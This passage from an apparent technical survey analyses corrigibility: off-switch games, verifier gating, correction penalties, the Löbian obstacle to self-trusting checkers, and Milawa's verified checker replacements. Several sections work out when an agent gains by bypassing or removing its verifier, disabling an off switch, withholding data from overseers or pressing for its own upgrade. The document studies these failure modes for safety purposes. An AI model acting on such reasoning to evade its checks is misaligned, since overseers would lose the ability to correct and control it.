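The theorem applies only if each safety margin exceeds 2B_max·γ/(1 − γ), where B_max is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The margin for caution is always less than α₄, while B_max is more than four times α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with such a low γ gives the next round less than a ninth of the weight of the present one, and would hardly ever invest in improving itself. Even if γ is 0.1, the sum in the formula passes a billion after ten rounds, so the bound is useful only if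 the errors are almost zero.

The theorem assumes that every successor agent inherits the same five scores, so a designer who relied on it would have to freeze the scores as well as the verifier. If somebody overwrites the scores, no general test can determine whether the altered agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this by describing an agent that does harm only if some other program eventually halts, and no algorithm can decide whether every program halts. It is feasible, however, to check for misbehavior within a limited number of steps.

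### Paying for upkeep

Holtman uses a compensating term like that of Soares and colleagues, and also gives the agent a reason to maintain whatever a correction will need. In his car factory example, the agent loses 10,000 units of reward at any step where a correction would leave it unable to reach a minimum score under its new goal.

He tests this in a simulation where the people press the button after step 6 and some outside process will disable electric-car production at step 10. The agent can stop that process at step 3 by building one car fewer. It does this only with the penalty, because without it the agent plans as though it will never have to switch to electric cars. The warehouse agent could face a similar penalty whenever its overseers would be unable to get a new checker running within a day. It would then repair a worn installer, a repair that Nayebi's later method discourages.

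The penalty protects only what the minimum score measures. Holtman gives the example of a sub-agent that makes petrol engines. His corrected goal penalizes finished petrol cars, so the agent has no reason to make sure it can stop the sub-agent.

Holtman's agent also has some reason to preserve its own reward function, including the part that takes effect after a correction. The compensation is based on the agent pursuing the post-correction goal as originally written. If the agent changed that goal in advance, it would do worse by the original standard and get no extra compensation. Holtman says that Soares and colleagues found no such incentive partly because their model places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can change it.

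A large enough bribe can still outweigh this incentive. In one simulation, the agent gives up its compensating term for six petrol cars. After Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent refuses until the offer reaches 5,006 cars. He warns that a very large penalty would make the agent devote a lot of resources to protection against unlikely events such as giant meteorites. It would also make extortion easier, because an agent threatened with a change to its reward function would hand over two cars even if the threat was not very credible.

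Applying the same penalty to every change to the verifier would give the agent a strong reason to avoid authorised upgrades. Even a one in 1,000 chance of an upgrade would carry an expected penalty of 10, as much as the warehouse agent expects to gain from all its normal work. The penalty would have to exempt authorised changes, so the agent would need a reliable way to recognise them.

One of Holtman's stop-button designs might help. An operations centre regularly sends signed messages that permit the agent to keep its current reward function, and if the messages stop, the agent treats this as a button press. Overseers could likewise issue permits for a particular checker and let them lapse when they wanted to replace it. The agent could steal the signing key to get around this, so the overseers would have to ensure that theft lowers its output. In Holtman's simulations, the agent leaves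 the button alone if interfering reduces that step's output by 1%, but presses or disables it if doing so raises output by 1%.

Holtman's main proof requires an action to have the same physical effects whichever reward function the agent is running. A gating verifier does not meet this condition, because the effects of a proposal depend on which verifier is installed. Holtman also describes a more complex agent that does not need the condition, but his proof for that agent is still about reward functions.

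Koen Holtman considers shutting an agent down completely less useful than having it accept changes while it keeps running, an idea he credits to his *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020). He thinks the real open problem is designing a corrected goal that makes the agent quickly accept authorised updates. Replacing a verifier poses much the same problem.

### Agents that want to be corrected

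Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have explored shutdown-seeking AI, which wants to be switched off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier agent of this kind, which gets a negative reward everywhere except in a shutdown state it can never leave. It shuts down as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but not very useful.

An agent that wanted its verifier replaced would not be safe in the way that an agent that wanted to be shut down would be. The preference would work like a bonus for every replacement, so the agent would have as much reason to bring about a worse verifier as a better one, and then to seek another. An agent that preferred its fallback action to any proposal would be closer to the one that wanted shutdown. If the fallback were to do nothing, that agent would be as idle as one that had shut itself down.

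## Off-switch games with a verifier in the human's place

A verifier that catches mistakes can be worth keeping for the agent's own purposes, and the off-switch game provides a way to measure that benefit. Agents in the game defer to a human because they expect a better outcome if they do, and they need no compensating term or special ranking of goals. The overseer in the published versions is always a human or a model standing in for one, so the calculations about verifiers are extrapolations.

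### Why an uncertain agent waits

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a game between a robot and a human. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act at once, bypassing the human. This yields U_a, the value of the action to the human.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Announce the action and wait. The human then lets it go ahead, for U_a, or switches the robot off, for 0.

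The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what U_a is. The human knows, although she cannot write down her whole utility function for the robot. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U_a) · U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

where π(U_a) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. The first term is the value of waiting and the second is the value of the robot's best alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when U_a is at least zero. If the robot thinks the action could be good and could be bad, Δ is positive.

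*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A robot called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

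Asking helps only because Alice's answer depends on what the hotel is worth to her. If she answered at random, waiting could never beat the better of booking and doing nothing. For a human who is merely unreliable, and a robot whose belief about U_a follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with U_a, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her choices track U_a, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. A nearly certain robot will therefore not wait for an unreliable human. In the paper's example, a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI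 off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is only boundedly rational, the robot must be uncertain for it not to disable the switch.

Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Uncertainty beyond that strengthens the incentive to wait but makes the robot less useful, and the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

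### A verifier in the human's place

Suppose an action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4, and the fallback action is worth 0. Acting unchecked has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. A perfect check would allow the action only when it is worth +4, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The agent would therefore choose to be checked, just as the robot chooses to ask a rational human.

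Now suppose the verifier is sound but can prove only one good action in ten. It still blocks every bad action, but the agent gets only 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.24, which is less than 0.4, so the agent would rather have no verifier.

If the verifier rejects a fraction r of the good actions, the agent's expected payoff is 2.4(1 − r). Acting unchecked would give it 0.4, so it prefers to keep the verifier as long as r is below 5/6. In general, for an agent that would otherwise act unchecked, the break-even rejection rate is the expected loss from bad actions divided by the expected gain from good ones, which here is 2 ÷ 2.4.

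A rejection rate of five in six sounds generous, but it falls quickly as the proposer improves.

| Chance that a proposal is good | Value unchecked | Value with a perfect check | Break-even rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 83% |
| 0.90 | 3.10 | 3.60 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.3% |

If fewer than five in nine proposals were good, acting unchecked would be worse than the fallback. The agent would then do better with any sound verifier that approved at least some good proposals than without one.

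Proofs also take effort to find, whereas the off-switch game assumes that asking is free. An agent whose proposals are good 60% of the time would give up as much as 2 units of utility per proposal for a perfect check, but only 0.8 for a verifier that rejects half the good actions. If searching for a proof used up more than that, the agent would again prefer to act unchecked. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists free feedback among three assumptions that deference depends on, along with a rational human and a game that is played only once. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework in which a robot serves a human whose reward function it does not know.)

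A verifier's errors also differ from a human's. The unreliable human modeled by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly errs on unimportant choices, because her chance of error falls as the stakes rise. A proof checker may reject a planner worth 1,000 as readily as one worth 1, since whether a proof exists has little to do with how much the planner would gain. An agent that expected one of its blocked proposals to be very valuable would therefore have more reason to bypass a proof checker than to bypass this human.

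### What an agent can learn from a check

In the off-switch game, the human knows what the action is worth to her, and the robot can find out only by waiting for her answer. Even a perfect verifier has no such private information. A proof checker is a program whose verdict depends only on the proposal and its proof, so an agent that can run a copy of the checker can get the verdict in private before deciding what to do. It therefore learns nothing from having the original check its proposal.

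*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a game in which the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. It proves that if the human's observations tell her nothing about the situation beyond what the AI's observations already reveal, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI never defers. The result applies here because the copied checker puts the overseer in that position.

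Neth distinguishes deferring from learning. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation, provided that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. But when Rob defers to Alice, he gains information and loses an option, because he can no longer book the hotel after she says no. A gate likewise removes the option to act after a refusal.

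In the example with +4 and −5, an agent could compare being gated with running a private copy.

| Share of good actions rejected | Gated | Private copy | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| Half | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Nine in ten | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the last row, an action the copy has rejected is still worth about 0.17 on average, so the agent takes it anyway. The gate never does better than the copy, and it does as well only when the agent would have obeyed the rejection voluntarily, that is, when the verifier rejects at most five out of six good actions.

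Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem at the end of their paper. In their game, the human is the robot's only source of information about the objective. A robot with another source might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide whether to act. Clark treats the lack of other sources as a third condition for deference, after calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. Designers can at least hope that this condition holds with a human overseer, but it fails from the start with a fixed checker whose code the agent can read.

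One reply is that real agents are bounded. Although a program's code determines its output, an agent that has not run the program may be unable to predict that output. If the check takes a day on a large computer, the verdict gives the agent new information. Suppose running a copy of the verifier lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 per proposal, while the overseers run the original with their own resources. With a perfect check, the agent gets 2.4 from the gate and 2.3 from the copy, so it has a small reason to keep the gate.

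That reason is fragile, though. Checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding it, and the proposer has already found it. In the suggester-verifier architecture, an agent that can write valid proofs will seldom be surprised by the checker's answer. The 0.1 would also shrink as the agent's hardware improved. Even if the copy still reduced the payoff by 0.1, a verifier that rejected nine good actions in ten would be worth bypassing, because acting with no check yields 0.4 with nothing deducted.

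Boundedness also weakens Good's theorem, on which the reply depends. Neth points out that exact updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should give some probability to updating wrongly. Such an agent can sometimes rationally refuse free information. An agent too limited to predict its verifier may therefore also be unable to rely on the theorem.

A better answer is to give the verifier information that the agent cannot copy. Wu and colleagues' statistical gate comes close, because it judges candidates on fresh test data that the candidates cannot control. As long as the agent cannot see those data or get equivalent data, the verdict gives it new information, much as Alice's answer does. But if the agent expected to disagree with some rejections, it would still prefer to see the verdict without being bound by it.

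### Agents with the wrong beliefs

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's reward are correct. In Carey's first game, a programmer's mistake can make these beliefs wrong. An AI system chooses between an action that yields a reward of 2 − 52θ and one that yields 1. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases the system's code contains a sign error, so the system takes the first reward to be 2 + 52θ.

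A system with the error always chooses the first action, whatever the human recommends, because it calculates that this will yield at least 2. When θ is 1, the human loses 50, and this happens often enough that the human loses on average under every strategy. Adding a shutdown option does not help, because the faulty system calculates that shutting down is not worthwhile for any value of θ, so it still ignores the human.

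The human does better if the programmers hard-code the system to obey a shutdown order. She recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the system takes the other one. A working system then yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, for an average of 0.9. But the order has to reach the system, and Carey's games about reusing a button's parts show how easily a faulty system can prevent this.

Hard-coded obedience resembles a frozen verifier, since neither depends on the agent agreeing with it. Carey's result suggests that designers should freeze the verifier even if, in theory, a well-built agent would want to keep it. Suppose the proposer in the earlier example is right 60% of the time but believes it is right 95% of the time. Its verifier rejects one good action in ten.

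| | Agent's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the verifier | 3.42 | 2.16 |
| Act unchecked | 3.55 | 0.40 |

The agent would remove a verifier that provides most of the value the agent produces. Overconfidence reduces the agent's incentive to keep the verifier, even though it also makes the verifier more necessary.

Neth makes a related criticism of the off-switch game. The game was attractive partly because designers would not have to write down the correct reward function, since the robot would defer anyway. But suppose Rob now thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, and that her answer may not reflect what she wants. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answers are always right. If more than about 1.2% of them are wrong, Rob does better by booking without asking. Whether he defers then depends on his prior beliefs, and Neth thinks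 designers would presumably find it as hard to specify the right prior as the right reward. Neth accepts that going ahead looks acceptable if Alice is that likely to be misunderstood and Rob's prior is reasonable, but not if the prior is strange or the action is irreversible. He imagines Rob stopping climate change with a plan that permanently turns the sky orange.

A sound verifier removes half of this problem, because its approvals are never misleading about the property it checks. A rejection means only that the agent did not supply a valid proof, so an agent that takes it to mean the action is bad will often be wrong. With his numbers, Rob would prefer to act without a sound verifier once it rejected more than about 1.2% of the good bookings, almost the same threshold as before.

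Neth also argues that agents might not maximise expected utility. Designers might want an agent that pays special attention to worst cases, and such agents sometimes avoid information because it could mislead them. If the verifier is sound, however, that caution could make an agent favour keeping it. The gated agent never gets less than 0, whereas the unchecked agent sometimes gets −5, so a sufficiently cautious agent would prefer 0.24 with the verifier to 0.4 without it.

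### When each side sees something different

Agents can have good reasons not to defer even when nobody has made a mistake. In Garber and colleagues' File Deletion Game, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the AI knows whether the available code suits the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields 0:

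| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. The average rises to 7/4 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, because legacy code does little damage on the wrong system and the human can infer from a question that the code is modern.

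Garber and colleagues show that the AI can ask less often when the human knows more. Their example is a second version of the game, which has three operating systems. When the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI asks about both types of code, and the average payoff is 1. When she can see the whole number, the AI runs one type without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. Both are better off, but the human makes fewer of the decisions. Overseers who give a verifier better sensors therefore cannot assume that the agent will voluntarily submit more proposals to it.

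A proof checker also cannot infer anything from an agent's decision to consult it. Garber and colleagues study a human with the same limitation, who does not draw conclusions from the AI's decision to ask her. Giving this human more information can make the outcome worse, so an AI that wants to help her may have a reason to keep her less informed. They compare this to tampering with sensors. An agent could presumably have the same reason to withhold data from a verifier if the data would cause more mistaken rejections.

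Communication helps if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, because it can then always defer without loss. The warehouse agent cannot do this, because its strongest evidence for a new planner may be thousands of simulations, and its verifier accepts only proofs. The overseers could let the verifier consider simulations too, but it would then sometimes approve a bad planner. Allowing only slightly more communication might also backfire. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the AI one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

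Designers can make an agent defer without relying on the verifier's information. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that its agent defers in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. That agent is rewarded for waiting, so it would wait even for a verifier it could predict perfectly.

### Agents that choose when to ask

A frozen verifier checks every proposal, whereas an agent that could bypass its verifier without penalty would have to choose when to use it. Overman and Bayati (2025) model that choice over many steps in *The Oversight Game*. A fixed, pretrained policy proposes each action. The AI then chooses to "play" or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can correct the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she oversees.

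The paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which the human does not lose when the AI gains by acting alone instead of asking in a given state. First, the game must be a Markov potential game, in which a player who changes its own policy changes its value by the same amount as a single shared function. Second, apart from that shared function, the human must not benefit from the AI asking more often.

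The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward. Overman and Bayati subtract a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. In their gridworld, the large penalty is 50 and the small ones are 0.1 each. The overseeing penalty applies whether or not the AI asks. So if we ignore later steps, an AI that expects the human to oversee should ask whenever asking has more than a 0.2% chance (0.1 ÷ 50) of preventing an unsafe action.

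In the experiment, the pretrained policy had learned an efficient route before the researchers added lava in three places along it. The simulated human could recognise lava but knew nothing about the goal, and corrected the AI by choosing a safe move at random. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the share of steps on which the human intervened fell from about half to 28%. This overseer is much like a verifier with a safety specification, which can tell that a move is forbidden without knowing what the agent should do. Overman and Bayati also tried the method on 144 scenarios in which AI assistants use tools such as email and smart locks. They report fewer safety violations, but a second language model played the human.

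The shared reward favors asking partly because it leaves out the task. When the overseer blocks a good action, the AI loses nothing except the asking and overseeing costs and, in the gridworld, a small charge for each extra step. The warehouse agent, by contrast, would lose the whole value of the planner. Overman and Bayati bound the task loss: if each correction reduces the expected value by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A verifier that replaces excellent proposals with a poor fallback has a large ε, so the bound still allows a large loss.

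They also consider players whose rewards differ. If each reward is a shared part plus a private part no larger than κ, a choice to play that benefits the AI can leave the human worse off by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). When κ is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, this bound is 40, nearly as much as the penalty for a violation. Small differences between U_N and what the overseers want could therefore matter a great deal when an agent runs for a long time.

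Competition can put an agent that asks first at a disadvantage. Agents that would each defer on their own may not do so together, according to *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond. If each expects the other to act without consulting anyone, waiting means falling behind. Two companies with self-improving agents could face the same pressure if one company's verifier took a week to approve each change.

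The Oversight Game assumes that both sides know the rewards and the risks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives each side private information. In one example, a robot arm is about to retrieve an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the human operator cannot see. The retrieval is worth −840 to her if the shelf is damaged and +430 if it is sound. She thinks the chance of damage is 30%, so she expects the retrieval to be worth 49. The robot does not know how much she minds accidents, and it assigns a 50% chance to her wanting to stop a dangerous retrieval.

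Asking costs 100 and overseeing costs nothing. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, it should ask whenever the chance that she would want to stop exceeds

cost of asking ÷ (harm avoided − cost of overseeing) = 100 ÷ 840 ≈ 12%

The actual chance of damage is 50%, so the robot asks, and an operator who minds accidents stops it. But if the operator does not treat the question as a warning, she relies on her own estimate and oversees only if it is above 430 ÷ 1,270, or about 34%. If her estimate is 30%, she would let the robot go ahead, so it has no reason to ask, and the shelf comes down.

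Like the second operator, a standard proof checker evaluates only the proof, not the agent's decision to submit it. If the target theorem does not cover collapsing shelves, an agent that knows about the bracket cannot use the checker to warn anyone. An ordinary agent could withdraw the proposal, but Tong's robot has to play or ask, because a fixed policy makes the proposals. Designers could let agents flag a doubtful proposal, which would then require a stricter proof or go to a human. The flag would be informative only if agents used it sparingly.

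With repeated rounds, Tong's operator can recover from the mistake. A retrieval from the damaged shelf causes a visible accident 90% of the time, and a sound shelf never does, so after one accident she knows the shelf is damaged. The robot can also ask, even though she will ignore the first question, because the question changes her beliefs for the next round. Asking is better than never asking if the chance that she would want to stop exceeds the earlier 12% divided by γ. A frozen verifier would not learn from the accident or the question, so it would keep approving the same retrieval until the overseers replaced it.

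## Whether a verifier can approve its own replacement, in logic and in theorem provers

A new verifier is a proposal, so the overseers or the agent can submit it to the old verifier for checking. A shutdown button, by contrast, cannot check whether pressing it is a good idea. If the old verifier could reliably tell good replacements from bad ones, designers would have less need to make the agent neutral about replacement, because bad replacements would fail the check. Logic limits how far this can work for a proof checker, but one theorem prover has safely replaced its own checker ten times. Its builders were not designing an agent, so the applications to the warehouse and to changes of verifier are inferences from their work.

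### What the old checker would have to prove

In the suggester-verifier architecture, where the agent takes a proposed action only with a proof that it is at least as good as the fallback action, installing a new checker is an action like any other. Suppose the warehouse agent checks proofs in a theory T, and its successor would check them in a theory T′. Fallenstein and Soares build the required proof from three claims:

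1. The value of the change is the average value of what the successor would do, over everything it might observe.
2. The successor's fallback policy would do at least as well as the current fallback action.
3. Whatever it observes, the successor will do at least as well as its own fallback policy.

Fallenstein and Soares assume that T can prove the first two claims, which depend on the environment. The third depends on how the successor reasons. Its code shows that after an observation o′ it either takes its fallback action, in which case there is nothing to prove, or takes an action a′ for which it has a valid proof in T′ of

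EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′))

The current agent therefore has to get from "T′ proves this inequality" to the inequality itself. For that, T must prove, for every statement φ of this kind:

If T′ proves φ, then φ.

People take this step whenever they rely on a proof checker. Fallenstein and Soares took it when they argued that the architecture never does worse than its fallback policy, and they wanted the agent to be able to justify a successor by the same argument.

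### The Löbian obstacle

The simplest successor uses the same theory, so T′ = T. Let φ be the statement "0 = 1". The conditional then means that T never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So if T proves the conditional for every φ, T is inconsistent, and a proof in T is no evidence that a statement is true.

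By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ, so it doesn't help to require the conditional only for the inequalities the agent needs. To see why the theorem holds, suppose T proves the conditional, and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

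The agent needs the conditional for every action a′ the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T would then have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. ZFC does not prove this of a sensible fallback policy, so an agent that reasons in ZFC cannot use this argument to approve a successor with the same checker and a better planner.

Nik Weaver describes a simpler case in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). A machine is allowed to perform an action only after it has proved a certain sentence. It builds an assistant to look for proofs in the same formal system, and the assistant reports that it has found one. The machine has then established that the sentence is provable, but it cannot conclude that the sentence is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though the outcome of the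 check is already established. If the proof is astronomically long, the machine can never act.

The obstacle also applies to stronger theories. Suppose T′ has all the axioms of T and some more. Any contradiction in T would also be a contradiction in T′, so if T could prove that T′ is consistent, it could also prove its own consistency. A consistent T therefore cannot prove that its extensions are consistent, let alone that everything they prove is true.

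### The price of too much trust

Adding the missing trust to T as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares use the procrastination paradox to show how the same mistake can arise outside formal logic. An agent wants somebody to press a certain button, which has nothing to do with shutdown, and does not care when. Each day it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation the next day. It reasons that if it waits, then tomorrow it will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so waiting does no harm. The same reasoning works every day, so the agent never presses the button.

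In the formal version, pressing the button is the fallback action. An agent using ZFC cannot complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle thus protects this agent from the paradox, and any solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. Fallenstein and Soares report that two attempted solutions did bring it back, including a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

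The paradox could also affect an authorised replacement. Suppose the overseers tell the warehouse agent to install a stricter checker whenever it likes. If the agent trusted its successors completely, it could leave the job to them, and each successor could do the same forever, always with an argument that the checker would be installed. A deadline would prevent this, because on the last day no later successor could do the job in time.

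### Falling and rising sequences of theories

An agent that cannot approve a successor with the same theory can still approve one with a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence of theories, from earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, that starts with T₀ = ZFC. T₁ is T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, and so on down the sequence. After seven rewrites the agent is using ZFC and cannot approve another successor in this way. Every theory in the sequence is consistent if ZFC is consistent with an extra axiom about very large infinite sets.

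Designers could start from T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ instead, which would last more than 2,700 years at one rewrite a day. But every rewrite, however trivial, would use up a level, and each successor would be able to prove slightly less than the one before. As the agent approached T₀, it would also have more to gain from an authorised replacement that put it back at the top, so it might try to influence its overseers to authorise one.

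Fallenstein constructed a second sequence in 2013. All its theories are sound, and each theory Tₙ proves that statements of a restricted kind are true if the next theory, Tₙ₊₁, proves them. These statements claim that something holds for every number ℓ, where a computer could check any particular ℓ. If the environment is computable, "for every ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world up to time ℓ" is such a statement. The index goes up instead of down, so the agent can approve an unlimited series of rewrites.

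Comparisons of expected utility do not have this form at first, because they involve sums over an endless future. Fallenstein and Soares therefore discount later utility, which limits how much utility can remain after any given time. If the first step counts fully and each later step counts half as much as the one before, everything after step 10 is worth at most 1/512 in total. They then require, for every pair of cut-off times, that the utility of the action up to the first cut-off, plus the most it could still yield afterwards, be at least the utility of the fallback up to the second. A computer can check any single pair if the utilities and discounts are computable fractions, and meeting the condition for all pairs is equivalent to the original comparison.

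The rising index does not mean that the agent can approve ever stronger checkers. Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if no number ℓ encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in it. That statement has the permitted form, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Tₙ could not prove this if Tₙ₊₁ were simply Tₙ with more axioms. In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

### Gödel machines

Fallenstein and Soares treat Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to carry on unchanged. They count this as rewriting itself into an identical agent. On this reading, changing the proof searcher or the checker is a rewrite like any other, and the machine needs a proof that rewriting is better than not rewriting. It cannot approve a new machine that checks proofs in the same theory, because it cannot prove that the theory is consistent. It could move to weaker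 and weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider that undesirable.

The machine also cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better than leaving itself unchanged. It cannot prove that its theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out that its own checker would accept a proof of anything. In that case, its proposer might happen to find a "proof" in favour of the best possible policy, and the checker would accept it, so the unchanged machine might end up with that policy by accident.

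One kind of replacement seems to escape both problems. Suppose the machine can prove that a new checker gives the same verdict as the old one on every input. If speed makes no difference to what it does, it will act identically under either checker, so it can prove that they are equally good without trusting the theory at all. A rule that asks only for "at least as good" would then allow the replacement. Most useful replacements do not meet this condition, since designers usually want a new checker to accept something the old one would not. (Later systems inspired by the Gödel machine mostly avoid the issue by testing rewrites instead of proving them useful.)

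### A theorem prover that replaces its checker

Jared Davis found a less restrictive condition that still avoids the obstacle. For his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, he built Milawa, a program that finds and checks mathematical proofs, and presented it in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009). Milawa's kernel is about 2,000 lines of Lisp. About 800 of those lines are the original proof checker, which accepts only proofs written out in full using the basic rules of the logic. The rest processes commands to prove theorems, define functions and, with the SWITCH command, install a new proof checker.

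Before the kernel carries out a SWITCH command, the user must prove a statement that Davis and Myreen, in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2015), call the fidelity claim. In simplified form, it reads:

Whenever the new checker accepts something as a proof, there is a proof of the same conclusion that the original checker accepts.

The checker currently in use must accept a proof that its replacement accepts only conclusions the original checker could have accepted, which makes each replacement conservative. Because this proof always refers to the original checker, small deviations cannot build up over a series of replacements.

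The rule that derives "B or A" from "A or B" is a simple example of how such a proof works. The original checker has no single step for this, but its basic rules allow the user to write down "not A, or A" and combine it with "A or B" to get "B or A". Davis wrote a function that turns any use of the short step into this longer series of steps, and he proved that the function always produces a valid proof with the right conclusion. The new checker can therefore accept the short step directly, without anyone running the function.

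Davis could not go straight from the original checker to the full theorem prover, because a proof of the fidelity claim in basic steps would have been impossibly large. He went through ten replacements instead, each of which shortened the proof for the next. To illustrate the effect, Davis and Myreen took one proof, that Milawa evaluates expressions correctly, and constructed and checked it at every level. The table gives its size at each level in millions of conses, the pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

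| Level | New steps the checker accepts | Size (millions of conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic rules only | Not completed | – |
| 2 | Simple rules about "and", "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Rules about equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork for later levels | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Reasoning from recorded assumptions | 1,049 | 3,120 |
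| 6 | The core of splitting a problem into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Recorded steps of replacing terms with equal ones | 171 | 1,430 |
| 9 | Such replacements without the record | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Replacements that hold only under conditions | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All of Milawa's remaining methods | 27 | 163 |

At level 1, the attempt failed after using more than 25 GB of memory. Checking took almost nine hours at level 2 and less than three minutes at level 11. The improvement depends on the proof, since a checker that is good at splitting cases helps little with a proof that has few cases.

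The proofs that justify the replacements contain 13,563 theorems and fill 8.4 GB. The proof for level 2 alone involves 4,188 theorems and fills 1.7 GB, although about 80% of its definitions and theorems belong to general libraries. In 2009, Davis checked all the proofs on three computers, which took between 13.8 and 31.2 hours.

Milawa finds these proofs with its own theorem prover, a program of about 100,000 lines. Nobody has to trust this program in advance, because the kernel checks the proofs it produces. The division of labour is the same as in the suggester-verifier architecture, with the large program as the proposer. Milawa shows that a proposer can supply the proofs for a better verifier while a small, fixed program controls whether it is installed. But the people using Milawa choose what it should prove, so it provides no evidence about what an agent with its own goals would do.

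### What the kernel rests on

Every later checker depends on the kernel, which at first had no formal proof behind it. Milawa's website describes the original checker as short enough for people to verify by the ordinary "social process" of mathematics. Davis and Magnus Myreen then worked on a computer-checkable proof in another theorem prover, HOL4. They had to show that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows the logic, and that the system running the kernel executes its code correctly.

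An ordinary Lisp system is too large for the last of these. In *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover* (2011), Myreen and Davis presented a new one, Jitawa, with 7,500 lines of verified machine code. By 2015, Jitawa had grown to 8,200 lines and the kernel had shrunk to 1,700. The final theorem shows that the kernel, running on Jitawa, never reports a false statement as proved, whatever commands the user gives it, including any use of SWITCH. Running through all the replacements on Jitawa took five days, about eight times as long as on a fast ordinary Lisp system.

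The work uncovered no way to make Milawa prove something false. In an earlier paper, also called *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Myreen and Davis describe two minor bugs that they fixed. One was a missing entry in a table of functions, and the other let the kernel accept definitions with badly formed parameter lists.

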